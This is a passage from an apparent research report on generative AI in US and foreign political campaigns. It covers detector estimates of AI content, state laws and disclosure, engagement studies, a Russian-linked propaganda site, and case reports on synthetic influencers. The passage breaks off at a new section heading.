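The rise from 2024 to 2025 was statistically significant for all three legislative races. For mayors, the significant rise came a year earlier. The most dramatic figure, for the US House in 2025, comes from six special elections with 12 candidates. Regular state legislative elections took place in 44 states in 2024 but only two in 2025. The table therefore compares different candidates in different places, so some of the change may come from who was running.

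About 97% of the candidates scored above zero. Pangram hardly ever gives a score of exactly zero, even to text that a person wrote, so this doesn't mean that 97% used AI.

#### How far the detectors can be trusted

The researchers treat their figures as a lower bound on AI use. That is reasonable for text, because independent evaluations found that Pangram rarely flags human writing, and it may well miss AI drafts that staff have rewritten. But the image figure could be too high.

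The researchers tested the image detector on 340 images from an earlier study, which had classed half of them as AI-made. The detector disagreed with the earlier labels on 21.7% of the images. Of all 340, 16.5% were AI images it missed and 5.2% were ordinary images it flagged as AI-made. It therefore missed about a third of the 170 AI images and flagged about 10% of the 170 ordinary ones.

When most images are real, false positives can make up most of what a detector flags. Suppose a campaign posts 1,000 images, 20 of them AI-made, and the detector catches two thirds of the AI images but wrongly flags 5% of the others. It flags about 13 AI images and 49 ordinary ones. That is 6.2% of all the images, close to the 6.1% the researchers found, although the true share in this example is 2%. With the 10% false positive rate from the test, the detector would flag about 10% of images even if none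 were AI-made. It must therefore wrongly flag a smaller share of campaign photos than of test images, but nobody knows how much smaller.

The trend is more reliable than any single year's figure. If the detector wrongly flags the same share of ordinary images every year, its mistakes add about the same amount to all three years' figures and can't produce a rise.

#### Which candidates use it most

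Incumbents' campaigns scored 0.014 lower than challengers' on the 0-to-1 scale, a difference of about 20%, after the researchers accounted for party, funding, type of race and state law. Candidates for open seats fell in between. This fits the idea that cheap tools appeal most to campaigns without an established operation.

Candidates at the 75th percentile of funding, with about $238,000, scored about 4% higher than those at the 25th, with about $20,000. If the main users were campaigns too poor to pay for content, the candidates with less money would have scored higher. The difference is tiny, though, and the candidates with the least money are the most likely to have no website to score.

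Party also made little difference. Republican candidates scored about 5% higher than Democrats, whereas Republican sponsors paid for 81% of the AI ads in the Wesleyan count. Travis Ridout, a co-director of the project, told Rogelberg that campaigns worry about how their own voters will react to a new technology, and that Republican voters are more likely to accept AI ads. Campaigns could worry a lot about a conspicuous television ad and hardly at all about an AI-drafted page on road repairs.

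#### State laws

Twenty-six states passed laws between 2019 and 2025 that ban deceptive AI content in elections or require it to be labeled. The study found that candidates in these states do not produce measurably less AI content overall, though those in federal races produce modestly less.

The researchers compared candidates in the same state before and after its law took effect, adjusting for changes that affected every state in a given year. Across all offices, the estimated difference was −0.018 (95% confidence interval −0.059 to 0.023), which is consistent with a small decrease, no difference or a small increase. For federal candidates alone, it was −0.035 (−0.064 to −0.005). For state candidates, it was −0.026, which is close to the federal estimate, but the interval included zero. The results don't show that the laws worked differently for federal and state candidates.

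The federal result is also fragile. The dataset has more than 900 federal candidates from 2024 and only 18 from 2023 and 2025, so very few states allow a real before-and-after comparison. In a separate regression, which mostly compared states with one another, there was slightly more AI content where laws existed, about 6% more under labelling laws and 15% more under bans. States that passed laws may simply be places where campaigns use more AI. The researchers say none of this shows that the laws changed anyone's behaviour, and most of the laws cover only deceptive content.

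#### Disclosure

Hardly any candidates told the public that they used AI. The researchers searched the text of all the campaign websites and found one such statement. They also checked 505 X posts with images that the detector had flagged, and neither the candidates nor X had labelled any of them. Some of those images were probably real photographs with nothing to disclose, so the true disclosure rate could be somewhat above zero.

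Labels were much more common on paid ads, appearing on 27% of those in the October count. The comparison makes ads look better labeled than they are, because the Wesleyan staff find them partly by searching for labels.

Spending records add little information. In the study, 129 candidates reported paying for AI tools, and the detectors found no AI content from about half of them. Most of the popular tools handle phone calls, text messages or meeting notes. Only four candidates paid for software that can generate images or other media, and a campaign that uses a free tool has no spending on it to report.

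### Images from ordinary users, and misinformation

The images in the detector test came from a study of ordinary users by Zhiyi Chen and colleagues. *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* reports that they used GPT-4o, an earlier OpenAI model, which flagged roughly 12% of the images in X posts about the 2024 presidential election as AI-made. A human check found a false positive rate of 6.5%. If that means the model wrongly flagged 6.5% of non-AI images, the true share of AI images was nearer 6%. If it means that 6.5% of the flagged images were not made by AI, the true share was about 11%.

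Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, gave a far smaller number, saying that AI content made up less than 1% of the election misinformation its fact-checkers rated in 2024. That figure is probably too low, because fact-checkers choose which claims to examine and can miss that an image was made with AI. Meta also had an interest in reporting a low figure.

These shares look contradictory only when the denominators are left out:

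| Share | What AI accounts for | Out of |
|---|---|---|
| About 1.4% | Spending on ads with some AI | All US political ad spending, 2026 |
| 6.1% | Images that a detector flagged | Images from candidates, 2023 to 2025 |
| 7.6% | Text samples that a detector flagged | Text samples from candidates, 2023 to 2025 |
| About 12% | AI-made images | Images in X posts about the 2024 presidential election |
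| Under 1% | AI-made items | Election misinformation that Meta's fact-checkers rated, 2024 |

An invented example shows how the last two can both be true. Users post 100,000 election images, of which 12,000 are AI-made, and most of those are jokes, cartoons or flattering portraits that make no factual claim. Fact-checkers rate 2,000 items as misinformation, mainly false text, old photographs with wrong captions and misleadingly edited videos. Only 15 of these contain an AI image. AI then accounts for 12% of the images and 0.75% of the misinformation.

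Meta's figure is therefore a poor measure of volume. An AI-generated picture of a candidate as a superhero adds to the political content in people's feeds and may affect how they see the candidate, but no fact-checker would rate it.

### How much has volume grown?

The share of content made with AI sets an upper limit on how much AI increased the total volume. Across text and images, the detectors flagged about 6.5% of the candidates' material. If every flagged item was an extra one, candidates put out 100 items where they would otherwise have put out 93.5, a rise of about 7% (v = 1.07 in the earlier formula). If some AI items replaced human-made ones, v was lower.

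With v at 1.07, the total effect falls if the average effect per item, counting both exposure and persuasion, drops by more than about 6.5%. The tenfold increase in the earlier examples does not appear in these data. The limit is rough, because AI can also help staff work faster without producing anything a detector would flag, and an average over thousands of campaigns may hide a few that post a great deal.

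The data also stop in 2025 and exclude video because of cost. Veo 3 and Sora 2 made video cheap to produce that year, so the study missed the kind of content most likely to have multiplied. The Wesleyan count includes video, but only in paid ads. Neither dataset covers a supporter's TikTok clips, an invented soldier on Instagram or the clusters of pro-Trump avatars.

Private messages are even harder to count, because texts, group chats and phone calls leave no public archive for researchers to search. The fake Biden call of 2024, for example, would not appear in any of the shares above. Short videos and private messages cost almost nothing to send, so the large increases in volume needed to make up for lower engagement could be happening where nobody has counted.

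## Engagement: does AI-made content get less attention per item?

If AI raised candidates' output by at most about 7%, as the counts for 2023 to 2025 suggest, a fairly small loss of attention per item could cancel the gain. Views would best measure that loss, but most researchers use likes, comments and shares. These are only a rough substitute for *e*, the impressions per item in the earlier formula, because many people watch a video without reacting to it.

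An ideal study would have the same account post on the same topic to the same followers, sometimes using AI-made content and sometimes not. Real studies fall short in different ways, and their results depend heavily on what they compare AI-made items with.

### Election pictures in 2024

Chang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *The Meme Is the Message*, collected 239,526 Instagram images about the US presidential election from April to August 2024. They used an OpenAI detector to flag AI-generated images and a language model to identify memes (joke pictures that people copy and adapt, usually with text). They then estimated how likes and comments varied with format and topic, adjusting for each account's follower count.

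AI-generated pictures got less engagement than other election pictures, while memes got more, by 0.25 to 0.35 standard deviations. The disadvantage of AI-generated pictures was smaller or absent when they were also memes. The researchers attribute the spread of these memes to the human work of choosing an image and fitting it to a joke that people recognise.

Comparisons like this can mislead when the accounts that use more AI differ from those that use less. Suppose a well-known incumbent posts 100 pictures, 5 of them AI-made, each getting 1,000 likes. A little-known challenger also posts 100 pictures, 50 of them AI-made, each getting 50 likes. AI makes no difference within either campaign. But across both campaigns the AI pictures average 136 likes and the others 672, so AI seems to cut engagement by 80%.

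Candidates differ in this way. *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* found more AI content from challengers than from incumbents. On Instagram, the bias may run in the opposite direction. Chang and colleagues found that 139 leading accounts used AI for 8.4% of their images, compared with 5.2% among all users. Adjusting for followers removes only part of that difference. If popular accounts use more AI, this bias would tend to hide a loss of engagement, which makes the loss the researchers found more believable.

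Labeling errors probably also make the engagement gap look smaller than it is. A hand check of 500 images found that the automatic labels were 85% to 92% accurate. Because the data contained so few AI pictures, some of the images flagged as AI were probably real.

Some AI images drew many retweets. *Synthetic Politics* (Chen, Ye and colleagues, 2025), the source of the 12% figure above for AI images on X, looked at the accounts whose AI images people retweeted most. Replies to these accounts' AI images were more positive and less toxic than replies to their other images. This comparison holds the account constant, but the researchers picked accounts with many AI images that each drew many retweets, so the result can't show how the average AI image did.

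Payment and automation may also have produced some of the engagement that AI images appeared to earn. An earlier version of the paper, *Prevalence, Sharing Patterns, and Spreaders of Multimodal AI-Generated Content on X*, found that 82.8% of the 128 top accounts for AI images subscribed to X Premium, a paid service that gives posts priority in replies and searches. Many of these accounts also behaved like automated ones. Their scores for bot-like behaviour clustered around 0.2 and 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1, where a score above 0.5 suggests a bot.

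### The same authors on LinkedIn, with and without AI

*AI Writing on Social Media Is Associated with Greater Engagement and Productivity* (Wu, Ng and colleagues, 2026) compares each author's posts with one another to control for differences between accounts. It covers 995,629 public LinkedIn posts of at least 50 words, published by 420,288 authors from June 2025 to February 2026. A detector called EditLens scored each post from 0 (written by a person) to 1 (generated by AI), with AI-edited text in between.

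Most of these authors had only one post in the data, so the comparison within authors uses 559,149 posts by 106,968 people. A post that scored 0.1 higher than the same author's other posts got 1.5% more engagement (reactions plus comments). Going from 0 to 1 would correspond to about 16% more.

Nearly all of this came from the form of the posts. AI-assisted posts were longer and less often contained a link. A post twice as long as the author's others got 24% more engagement, and a post with a link got 17% less. The researchers estimated that ten such features accounted for 92.4% of the association between AI and engagement, including 59.9% for length and 34.0% for links. Requests to comment, share or follow, together with closing questions, accounted for 4.8%, while formatting and tone slightly reduced the association. Among posts with the same features, engagement hardly varied with the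 AI score.

The gain in engagement is an effect of AI if AI-assisted posts are longer because AI helps busy people write more. But people may instead use AI when they have more to say, such as when they announce a new job, and those posts might have been just as long and drawn the same engagement without it.

The researchers also followed 44,936 authors over time. They split each author's posting history at its midpoint and compared the two halves:

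| Change in the author's average AI score | Authors | Engagement per post | Number of posts | The two combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rose by at least 0.1 | 6,616 | +5.6% | +10.7% | +16.9% |
| Changed by less than 0.02 | 9,460 | +1.9% | −5.7% | −3.9% |
| Fell by at least 0.1 | 6,314 | −6.4% | +4.5% | −2.2% |

The last column is the product of the two changes. For authors who used more AI, it is 1.056 × 1.107 = 1.169, so their total engagement rose by about 17%. Both volume and attention per item increased, so there was no trade-off between them in this group.

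#### Why the 17% is not the effect of AI

Something else may have changed at the same time. For example, someone who starts a business or looks for work has reasons to post more often, write longer posts and use AI, and colleagues may react more because the news matters to them. Wu and colleagues note that authors who care more about going viral may be more likely to use AI. Authors whose AI scores fell also posted more, so people also post more for reasons other than using more AI.

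It's also doubtful how many of these authors took up AI. The first group's average score rose from 0.412 to 0.579, while the last group's fell from 0.580 to 0.414. Chance would produce these nearly opposite changes if most people write some posts with AI and some without, and the AI-heavy ones happen to fall in one half or the other. The median author in this analysis had only seven posts, so a few posts could change an author's average a lot.

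Comparing authors with each other gives yet another result. Authors whose average score was 0.1 higher got about 3.5% fewer reactions and 13.5% more comments per post, and about 1.4% less engagement in total. These figures adjust for follower counts, but the counts were missing for 63.2% of the posts. In the same data, AI is associated with slightly more or slightly less engagement, depending on the comparison. The within-author comparison is better because audiences differ much less between one author's posts than between authors.

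#### Why LinkedIn is a weak guide to elections

Politics was the main topic of only 1.6% of posts by the fifth of authors who used the most AI, compared with 5.9% for the fifth who used the least. The study also covers only text, where readers often fail to notice AI, whereas many viewers recognise a synthetic video. LinkedIn users have professional reasons to react politely to one another, unlike voters watching a campaign video.

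The reasons for the gain on LinkedIn also don't carry over well to campaigns. A third of it came from AI-assisted posts containing fewer links, but campaigns often post to send people to a donation or registration page. More than half came from length, which is unlikely to help a 15-second clip. The narrower lesson for campaigns is that readers don't seem to react any less to AI-assisted text when nothing tells them AI helped with it.

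### When people know that AI made it

TikTok posts labelled as AI-generated got about 7% to 8% fewer likes than comparable unlabelled posts, and about 7% less engagement overall, according to Sherlock Communications' *How Are Audiences Reacting To AI Content Labels*. The underlying study, *Made with AI* (Carney, Riveros and Tully, 2024), compared posts from before and after TikTok required creators to disclose AI-generated content. Science Says' *"Made with AI" gets lower engagement* puts the sample at 1,135,817 posts from 8,650 accounts.

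A platform's ranking system could produce such a gap by itself. If TikTok showed labelled posts to fewer people, likes would fall even if every viewer reacted as before. The researchers also ran eight experiments, in which no ranking system decides who sees a post, and again found that disclosure lowered engagement. Part of the loss is therefore probably a real reaction by viewers. (Why labels lower trust is a matter for the section on labels and surveys.)

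Other research on labels is mixed. Sørensen, in *AI labels reduce social media engagement*, reports a Copenhagen Business School study in which people were less willing to like or share posts labelled as AI-made, especially emotional posts. This is a disadvantage for campaigns, which rely on pride, fear and anger. But Lau, in *This Video Was Made by AI*, describes a study of short videos in which disclosing the use of AI raised engagement, even though viewers thought less of the videos' quality. Novelty or curiosity might explain the increase, and either could wear off.

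An account that labels its posts can make up a 7% loss in engagement per post by posting only about 7.5% more, provided that each extra post does as well as the others. Candidates' unpaid posts rarely lose even this much, because hardly any carry a label. Labels are more common on paid ads, but lower engagement matters less there.

Grok, the chatbot built into X, is a more extreme case of openly artificial content, since it replies to users under its own name. Migliarini, Ercevik and colleagues (2026), in *@GROKSET*, collected 182,707 conversations from March to October 2025, many of them about national politics, wars and other divisive subjects. They left out the post that opened each conversation and compared Grok's replies with those that people wrote:

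| Average per reply | People | Grok |
|---|---|---|
| Likes | 54.5 | 38.8 |
| Reposts | 4.00 | 3.74 |
| Replies | 4.48 | 2.55 |

These averages mix popular conversations with obscure ones. Within the same conversation, the estimated gap was 37.5% for replies and 8.3% for likes, much smaller than the 29% gap in likes in the raw averages.

Much of the shortfall in replies may have nothing to do with distaste for AI. Users usually call on Grok to answer a question or settle an argument, and a good answer ends the exchange. People also don't expect a chatbot to be hurt, pleased or persuaded by a response. An AI influencer with a name and a life story is meant to seem like someone who could be, so this study is a poor guide to how much engagement such an account would get.

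### Typical posts and viral posts

Average engagement on social media depends heavily on a few items. Posts in the LinkedIn study had a mean of 373 reactions and comments but a median of 76, and the top 1% had at least 5,074. Among the leading Instagram accounts that Chang and colleagues studied, posts with memes averaged 11,653 likes, while the median was 426. AI could therefore lower the engagement of a typical post and still raise a campaign's total, if it produced enough additional very popular posts.

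Suppose 1% of a campaign's human-made posts go viral and AI posts have half that chance. A campaign that makes 20 human-made posts can expect 0.2 viral posts, and one that makes 200 AI posts can expect one. This example overstates the benefit of volume because it assumes that each post's chance doesn't depend on the campaign's other posts. In the Instagram data, the number of followers predicted engagement better than anything about the picture, so an unknown candidate can't match a famous one's success rate just by posting more.

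There is some evidence that AI items do better among the most popular posts than elsewhere. In *The Synthetic Media Shift*, Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos (2026) studied about 150,000 cases in which users of X had marked pictures or videos as misleading through Community Notes, the platform's system for adding corrections. The researchers sorted the posts into AI-generated material, edited material, and real footage with a false caption or context. They called a post viral if its combined likes, reposts and replies put it in the top 1% for that month.

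AI-generated images made up 16.3% of all the flagged images but roughly a quarter of the viral ones, a ratio of 1.56. The ratio was 1.25 for AI-generated videos and 0.91 for real images with false captions, which were slightly less common among the viral posts.

People mostly responded to the AI items with likes. The researchers put likes, reposts and replies on a common scale and subtracted the score for likes from the scores for the other two, and AI-generated posts came out lowest. Likes vastly outnumber reposts and replies on X, as they did in the Grok data, so a measure of virality that adds up all three mostly counts likes. An AI picture can look viral by that measure even if relatively few people repost it, and a repost probably does more than a like to show a picture to new viewers.

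The data is limited as evidence about campaigns for two reasons. It compares AI fakes only with other misleading posts, so an AI picture that got more attention than a miscaptioned photograph may still have got less than an ordinary campaign video. It also includes only posts that received a note, and the median AI image waited 11.7 hours for its first note, against 9.4 hours for a miscaptioned image. If AI posts with few viewers escaped notes more often than other obscure fakes, the data would overstate how popular AI posts were.

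*The spread of synthetic media on X* (2024) also relied on Community Notes. It found 556 posts with synthetic images or video from December 2022 to September 2023, which together had more than 1.5 billion views, an average of about 2.7 million per post. Typical posts don't get that many views, with or without AI, so these posts are weak evidence of how much attention AI content usually gets. A successful AI-hosted YouTube channel is weak evidence for the same reason.

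Wu and colleagues studied a sample of posts that was not selected for popularity. Their main analysis used logarithms to keep a few huge posts from dominating. Comparing posts across different authors, they found about 0.9% more engagement for each 0.1 increase in the AI score. With raw counts, which give viral posts their full weight, the figure was about 5%. This fits the idea that AI helps the most popular posts more, although differences between authors could also explain it.

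### A Russian-linked site before and after AI

Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025) come closest to directly testing volume against quality in *Generative propaganda*, a study of DC Weekly. The website posed as an American news outlet and used invented journalists. In December 2023, the BBC and Clemson University's Media Forensics Hub exposed it as part of a Russian influence operation.

Until 20 September 2023, the site copied stories almost word for word from outlets such as The Gateway Pundit, a far-right American site, and RT, the Russian state broadcaster. From then on it used OpenAI's GPT-3 to rewrite stories, largely from Fox News and Russian state media. The researchers could date the change because the operators left notes from the model in some articles. One note described the tone as critical of American support for the war in Ukraine and cynical about NATO and the US government.

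The analysis covers 22,889 articles from April to November 2023. After the switch, the site published 2.4 times as many articles a day as before. Output had dropped in the two months before the switch, so the researchers used the earlier, busier period as the baseline to avoid exaggerating the increase.

Individual articles also mixed more topics. A statistical model estimated how much of each article belonged to each of 28 topics, and the researchers calculated the entropy of that mix, which is low when one topic dominates. Average entropy rose from 0.29 to 0.45. The change in sources is better evidence that the site as a whole covered a wider range of topics, because AI could translate Russian stories and give mainstream reports the slant the operators wanted. Coverage of guns and crime increased sharply between June and October, even after the researchers accounted for the wars in Ukraine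 and Israel.

To test quality, they randomly chose ten articles about the war in Ukraine from each period. The 880 American adults in the survey experiment rated how far they agreed with an article's main claim and how credible they found the website. People who read an article from either period agreed with its claim substantially more than people who hadn't read it. The older articles were slightly more persuasive, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance. Credibility ratings differed by only 0.012 on a scale from 0 to 1. A comparison of 20 articles could easily miss a small loss of quality.

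In the formula, *v* was 2.4 and *p* was close to 1, so total persuasion would have risen as long as the average article kept more than about 42% of its former readers (1 ÷ 2.4). But the researchers had no audience figures from which to estimate *e*, which is needed to tell whether greater volume made up for lower engagement. The survey didn't measure it either, because respondents read the articles at the researchers' request.

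The site is also an unusual comparison for a campaign. It copied its articles before it used AI, so its text was already cheap. Its operators may not have cared how many people read the average article, either. The operation planted more than a dozen invented stories, and tens of thousands of social media users, including members of Congress, repeated a false one about Ukraine's president buying luxury yachts. The other articles probably served mainly to make the site look like a real newspaper. A large volume of articles can be useful in this way even if almost nobody reads them, because it makes a few important stories more credible.

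### Influence operations with small audiences

CyberScoop's *Russian AI-generated propaganda struggles to find an audience* describes a long-running Kremlin campaign that used AI to create fake news sites and produced plenty of material, but did not reach a significant audience. This supports Simon and Altay's point that getting attention is harder than producing content.

Such cases don't show what AI propaganda usually achieves. OpenAI, Meta and Google publish threat reports about influence operations on their own services, and journalists cover many of the same ones, but they can only describe operations that somebody caught. Known operations may be less successful than unknown ones because investigators closed them before they could build an audience, or found them because their operators were careless. But a campaign that reaches millions attracts more scrutiny, so the most successful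 ones may be easier to find. Companies also have an interest in reporting that the operations they removed had little effect.

A small audience doesn't prove that AI lowered engagement, either. A new site with no followers or reputation would struggle to attract readers even with human writers. Showing that AI was the cause would require comparing the same operators' audience with and without it. The DC Weekly study includes that comparison for output and persuasiveness, but not for readership.

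### Where AI lowers engagement, and by how much

AI-made items tend to get less engagement when people can tell that AI made them. The labelled posts on TikTok and Grok's replies on X support this, and the plain AI pictures on Instagram probably do too. Unlabelled AI-assisted text gets about as much engagement as other text, at least on LinkedIn. Synthetic fakes on X can attract a great many likes, so AI content does not always get less engagement.

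When AI-made content gets less engagement, the loss is usually modest. Labels reduced engagement by about 7% on TikTok, and Grok got 8.3% fewer likes than people in the same conversations. The exception is the drop of more than a third in replies, which comes from a chatbot that people treat as a reference tool. None of these studies found a loss close to the 85% fall in views per post in the earlier example of unpaid videos. A fall that large would more likely come from followers not having time for 200 videos than from dislike of AI, but engagement per post doesn't show which is the cause.

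For candidates' own material, the lower engagement per item hardly changes the total. If every item that the detectors flagged was an extra one and each got 7% less engagement than a human-made item, total engagement still rose by about 6.5%, compared with 7% if there had been no loss per item. If the AI items replaced human-made ones, total engagement fell by about half a percent. The effect on total engagement therefore depends mostly on whether campaigns use AI to publish more or to save work.

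The largest gap in this evidence is campaign video. Most of the studies cover still pictures and text, and the videos in the Community Notes data are fakes, not campaign material. None of the studies compares a candidate's AI-made clips with the same candidate's ordinary ones since Veo 3 and Sora 2 were released, although viewers may be quickest to scroll past synthetic content in short video.

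## Case reports: AI influencers and synthetic voices

Most of the evidence about AI influencers and synthetic voices comes from individual cases that journalists, investigators and courts have described. These cases are better evidence of what can happen than of what usually happens.

### War news from synthetic presenters

In March 2026 the Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), part of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, described a network of 26 YouTube channels that published AI-made political videos in English and Russian. The channels had a combined 1,965,892 subscribers and more than 1.8 billion lifetime views, according to DFRLab's *AI-generated YouTube channels co-opt war coverage to farm nearly two billion views*.

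Software did most of the work that newsroom staff would normally do. The scripts showed signs of being written by a language model, synthetic voices narrated most of the videos, and five channels had AI-generated anchors at digital news desks. Image generators made thumbnails and banners, some with garbled lettering. On at least one channel, somebody had pasted a model's reply into the video descriptions without deleting its suggestions for further edits, so people were probably checking very little of the output.

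The operators also posted near-identical videos on different channels, some still carrying another channel's branding. Several channels covered Armenia and Azerbaijan in the summer and autumn of 2025, then switched together to Ukraine, and some later switched to Iran. DFRLab thinks the operators were testing which subjects drew the most viewers. When some channels disappeared during the research, new ones with the same features appeared.

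This case comes close to showing volume making up for low engagement. Some videos had fewer than ten views and others had millions, and the failures hardly mattered because each video cost so little. But the successes were concentrated in very few channels. One had more than a billion views, over half the total, while the other 25 averaged roughly 30 million each, and the smallest had 13 subscribers.

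The total of 1.8 billion views also overstates what AI achieved. The oldest account dates from 2007, and DFRLab suspects that the operators converted several older channels into content farms in 2025. The total counts lifetime views, so some may come from videos that people made years earlier.

Advertising was the likely source of income. DFRLab saw ads on the videos but could not determine whether the channels belonged to YouTube's partner programme, which shares ad revenue with its members. YouTube also runs ads on channels outside the programme and keeps the money. Members receive 55% of the ad revenue from ordinary videos. If advertisers paid an illustrative $2 per thousand views, 100 million views would earn a member $110,000. Views from Russia would earn nothing because Google stopped showing ads there in 2022.

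These view counts don't show whether the videos changed any votes. The audience was spread over Russia, the rest of Europe and English-speaking countries, so most viewers were not voting in the same election. The videos were about battles and diplomacy, and believing a false story about a destroyed Ukrainian port does not necessarily change a viewer's choice of candidate. Such stories could still shape opinion on aid to Ukraine, which matters in some elections, but DFRLab measured the network's size and methods, not its viewers' opinions. Even the ads in the experiment by Aggarwal and colleagues, which were meant to affect an election, changed turnout only slightly.

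### Invented people with real followers

The channels had presenters, but nobody was meant to care about them. An AI influencer depends on followers who do.

Jessica Foster, the invented American soldier, first appeared on Instagram at Thanksgiving 2025. Within four months she had more than a million followers, according to The Washington Post's *Thousands have swooned over this MAGA dream girl. She’s made with AI* (2026). By then her unknown maker had posted little more than 50 photos and videos, which drew more than 100,000 comments, or roughly 2,000 per post.

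The account carried no AI label. Some commenters called her a fake, but thousands of people responding to accounts like hers seemed to think the women were real. One of Foster's followers asked why she never replied. Her profile first sent followers to OnlyFans, a subscription site popular with pornography creators, which removed her because it accepts only verified human adults. She then moved to Fanvue, a smaller competitor that permits AI models and labels them. The posts the newspaper described showed her next to Trump and other leaders, and none asked people to vote.

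Danny Bones, a supposedly working-class British rapper, came closer to an actual election. He raps about immigration and national identity, and one video shows him in black military gear marked "Mass Deportation Unit". His videos have had millions of views on TikTok, and his songs hundreds of thousands of streams on Spotify, according to Mediatrends' *UK's first AI-generated political influencer*. An anonymous agency called the Node Project created him. Novara Media's *Revealed* later linked the agency to a music producer who had built his career mostly with black British rap and grime artists, and named a 3D animator as one of its founders.

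The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Meet the AI rapper funded by a far-right party* (2026) reported that Advance UK, a small party to the right of Reform UK, had paid the same agency for campaign material. The agency made the party's video for the Gorton and Denton by-election, partly from AI footage it already had. Experts and campaigners told the Bureau they thought no British party had paid for AI slop in a campaign before.

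It's hard to tell how many of his listeners knew that Bones was synthetic. New Statesman (2026) noted that his makers had given him "credible imperfections", such as scars on his face. After reporters exposed him, the Node Project presented itself as the victim of a media smear and urged supporters to buy paid memberships, according to EDMO's *The monetisation of outrage*. Anyone who joined after that could easily have found out, so the truth may not have mattered much to some fans. People are used to performers, including rappers, with invented names and biographies.

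In Brazil, which held a presidential election in 2026, the best-known case was "Dona Maria", a character whose creator used Google's Gemini. OECD's *AI-Generated Persona 'Dona Maria' Fuels Political Polarization in Brazil* (2026) reports that she went viral for aggressively attacking President Lula and the Supreme Court. Tech Policy Press' *Brazil’s 2026 Elections Are Its First Real Stress Test for AI Regulation* reports that in late April three parties in Lula's coalition asked the courts to suspend her profiles on four platforms for campaigning before the legal period. The parties argued that the profile did not clearly disclose its use of AI. Her creator admitted to earning about $200 a month from Instagram and had reportedly received offers from betting companies.

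Foster, Bones and Dona Maria each became known as a single character, but other creators have spread their effort over many accounts. The New York Times investigation that The Star republished found at least 304 TikTok accounts with AI-made Trump supporters, none of them identified as AI. Several had more than 35,000 followers and some posts had more than 500,000 views, although bots may have inflated the figures. Judging by the comments, many users took the avatars for real people.

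A founder of Doublespeed, a company that sells synthetic influencers to advertisers, estimated that each of these posts cost $1 to $3 to generate. At $3, a post with 500,000 views costs 0.6 cents per thousand views, compared with $25 for the paid ads in the earlier examples. A post with 100 views costs $30 per thousand, more than the ads. Cheap production therefore gives an advantage only to accounts that find an audience, and these accounts are overrepresented in the reported cases.

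### Money, politics or both

Most of the American personalities seem to have been created to make money. TikTok reviewed the 304 accounts and concluded that spammers had set them up to collect engagement. It found no sign of a covert influence operation. The company has an interest in that conclusion, but other cases are consistent with it. Emily Hart's maker, who also wanted to make money, told a reporter that he spent 30 to 50 minutes a day on her, according to Business Today's *Who is Emily Hart?* (2026). She gained 10,000 followers in a month. Daniel Schiff, who studies such accounts at Purdue University, told AFP that many of their makers use politics "as a means rather than an end".

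The motives behind Danny Bones and Dona Maria are harder to classify. Advance UK paid for persuasion, which the Node Project sold alongside memberships. Dona Maria's creator may well have cared about the message too, since $200 a month is a modest return for producing a viral character. Campaigns also create demand. Doublespeed's founder said that Democrats, Republicans and foreign parties had all approached his company and been turned down, while competitors accepted such contracts. The Republican National Committee denied any part in the pro-Trump accounts.

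The motive behind an account affects how many votes it is likely to move. Someone who sells MAGA T-shirts wants followers who already love Trump, because they are the likely buyers. A campaign trying to persuade would rather reach undecided people, who are less likely to buy the shirts. The most profitable AI influencers therefore probably have the least persuadable audiences. They might still encourage supporters to vote, or make a view look more popular than it is, which Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI believes is the purpose of the pro-Trump accounts.

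Operators who build an audience to make money can also transfer it to someone else or use it for another purpose. Joan Donovan, who studies media manipulation at Boston University, warned in the Washington Post article that operators could turn such accounts into a "bot army" for propaganda. The older channels in the YouTube network suggest how this might work, since a channel keeps its subscribers when its content changes.

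Tani (2026), in *Paid actors, AI writing*, described a business that pays actors to read AI-written scripts attacking Democrats. These "ghost creators" reached millions of viewers with nearly identical videos. The business presumably pays actors because it thinks real people hold viewers' attention better than generated ones, or attract less attention from moderators.

### What following a human creator does

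Good experimental evidence on human creators bears on whether a following is worth more than many separate posts. Chmel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *How social media creators shape mass politics*, recruited 4,716 Americans aged 18 to 45 who regularly used Instagram, TikTok or YouTube. From August to December 2024, they encouraged randomly chosen participants to follow five creators each. One group got progressive creators who mostly covered politics. Another got creators who mostly covered food, fashion, humour and similar subjects but had agreed to make about ten videos each on public issues such as health costs and climate change. A third group got creators who rarely mentioned politics, and a control group got no encouragement.

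Recommendations alone did little, so the researchers also offered some participants $20 every two weeks for answering questions about their assigned creators' non-political content. This paid group watched roughly 60 of those creators' videos over the whole period. The main results concern this group.

The researchers combined participants' policy views, donations, ratings of the parties and vote choice into one political index. In January 2025, both progressive groups were to the left of the control group. The second and last rows below are calculated from the published shares, assuming people watched a typical mix of each creator's videos.

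| | Mostly non-political creators | Mostly political creators |
|---|---|---|
| Share of videos that were political | 20% | 77% |
| Political videos among about 60 watched | 12 | 46 |
| Shift to the left (standard deviations) | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Shift per 10 political videos | 0.07 | 0.02 |

Creators who rarely talked about politics shifted their followers' views almost as much as political creators did, with about a quarter of the political content, so each of their political videos had roughly three times the effect. Participants also rated these creators as more trustworthy than the political ones, by 0.24 to 0.29 points on a five-point scale. The effects were larger among people who felt more connected to their creators. This kind of bond, in which a viewer feels close to somebody who doesn't know them, is called a parasocial relationship.

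Chmel and colleagues conclude that creators can gain influence through trust or through quantity. The mostly political creators relied on quantity. Their followers trusted them less but became about 50% more likely to name creators as the first place they would turn for political information.

The effects on voting are less certain. Followers of the political creators were six percentage points more likely to report voting for Kamala Harris than followers of the non-political ones, but only about three points more likely than the control group. The researchers are cautious about this result because the same people did not become more likely to report voting for Democrats in House or Senate races. Neither kind of creator raised turnout.

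The per-video comparison is rough too. The confidence interval around the 0.08 in the table includes zero. The two kinds of creators differed in more than how often they discussed politics, and people who like a creator may be easier to persuade for reasons unrelated to the bond. After correction for the many outcomes tested, the firmest results were greater political knowledge and more donations to liberal causes. Some of the authors help run the programme that sponsored the public-issue videos, although they had no access to the data.

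Paying participants could make the study either overstate or understate a creator's influence. A campaign can't pay millions of voters to take quizzes, and the people who received only recommendations reported about 30% as much extra viewing as the paid group. But people who choose a creator probably form stronger bonds than people who follow one for $20, so the study may understate a creator's effect on willing followers.

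### Can an AI influencer earn that trust?

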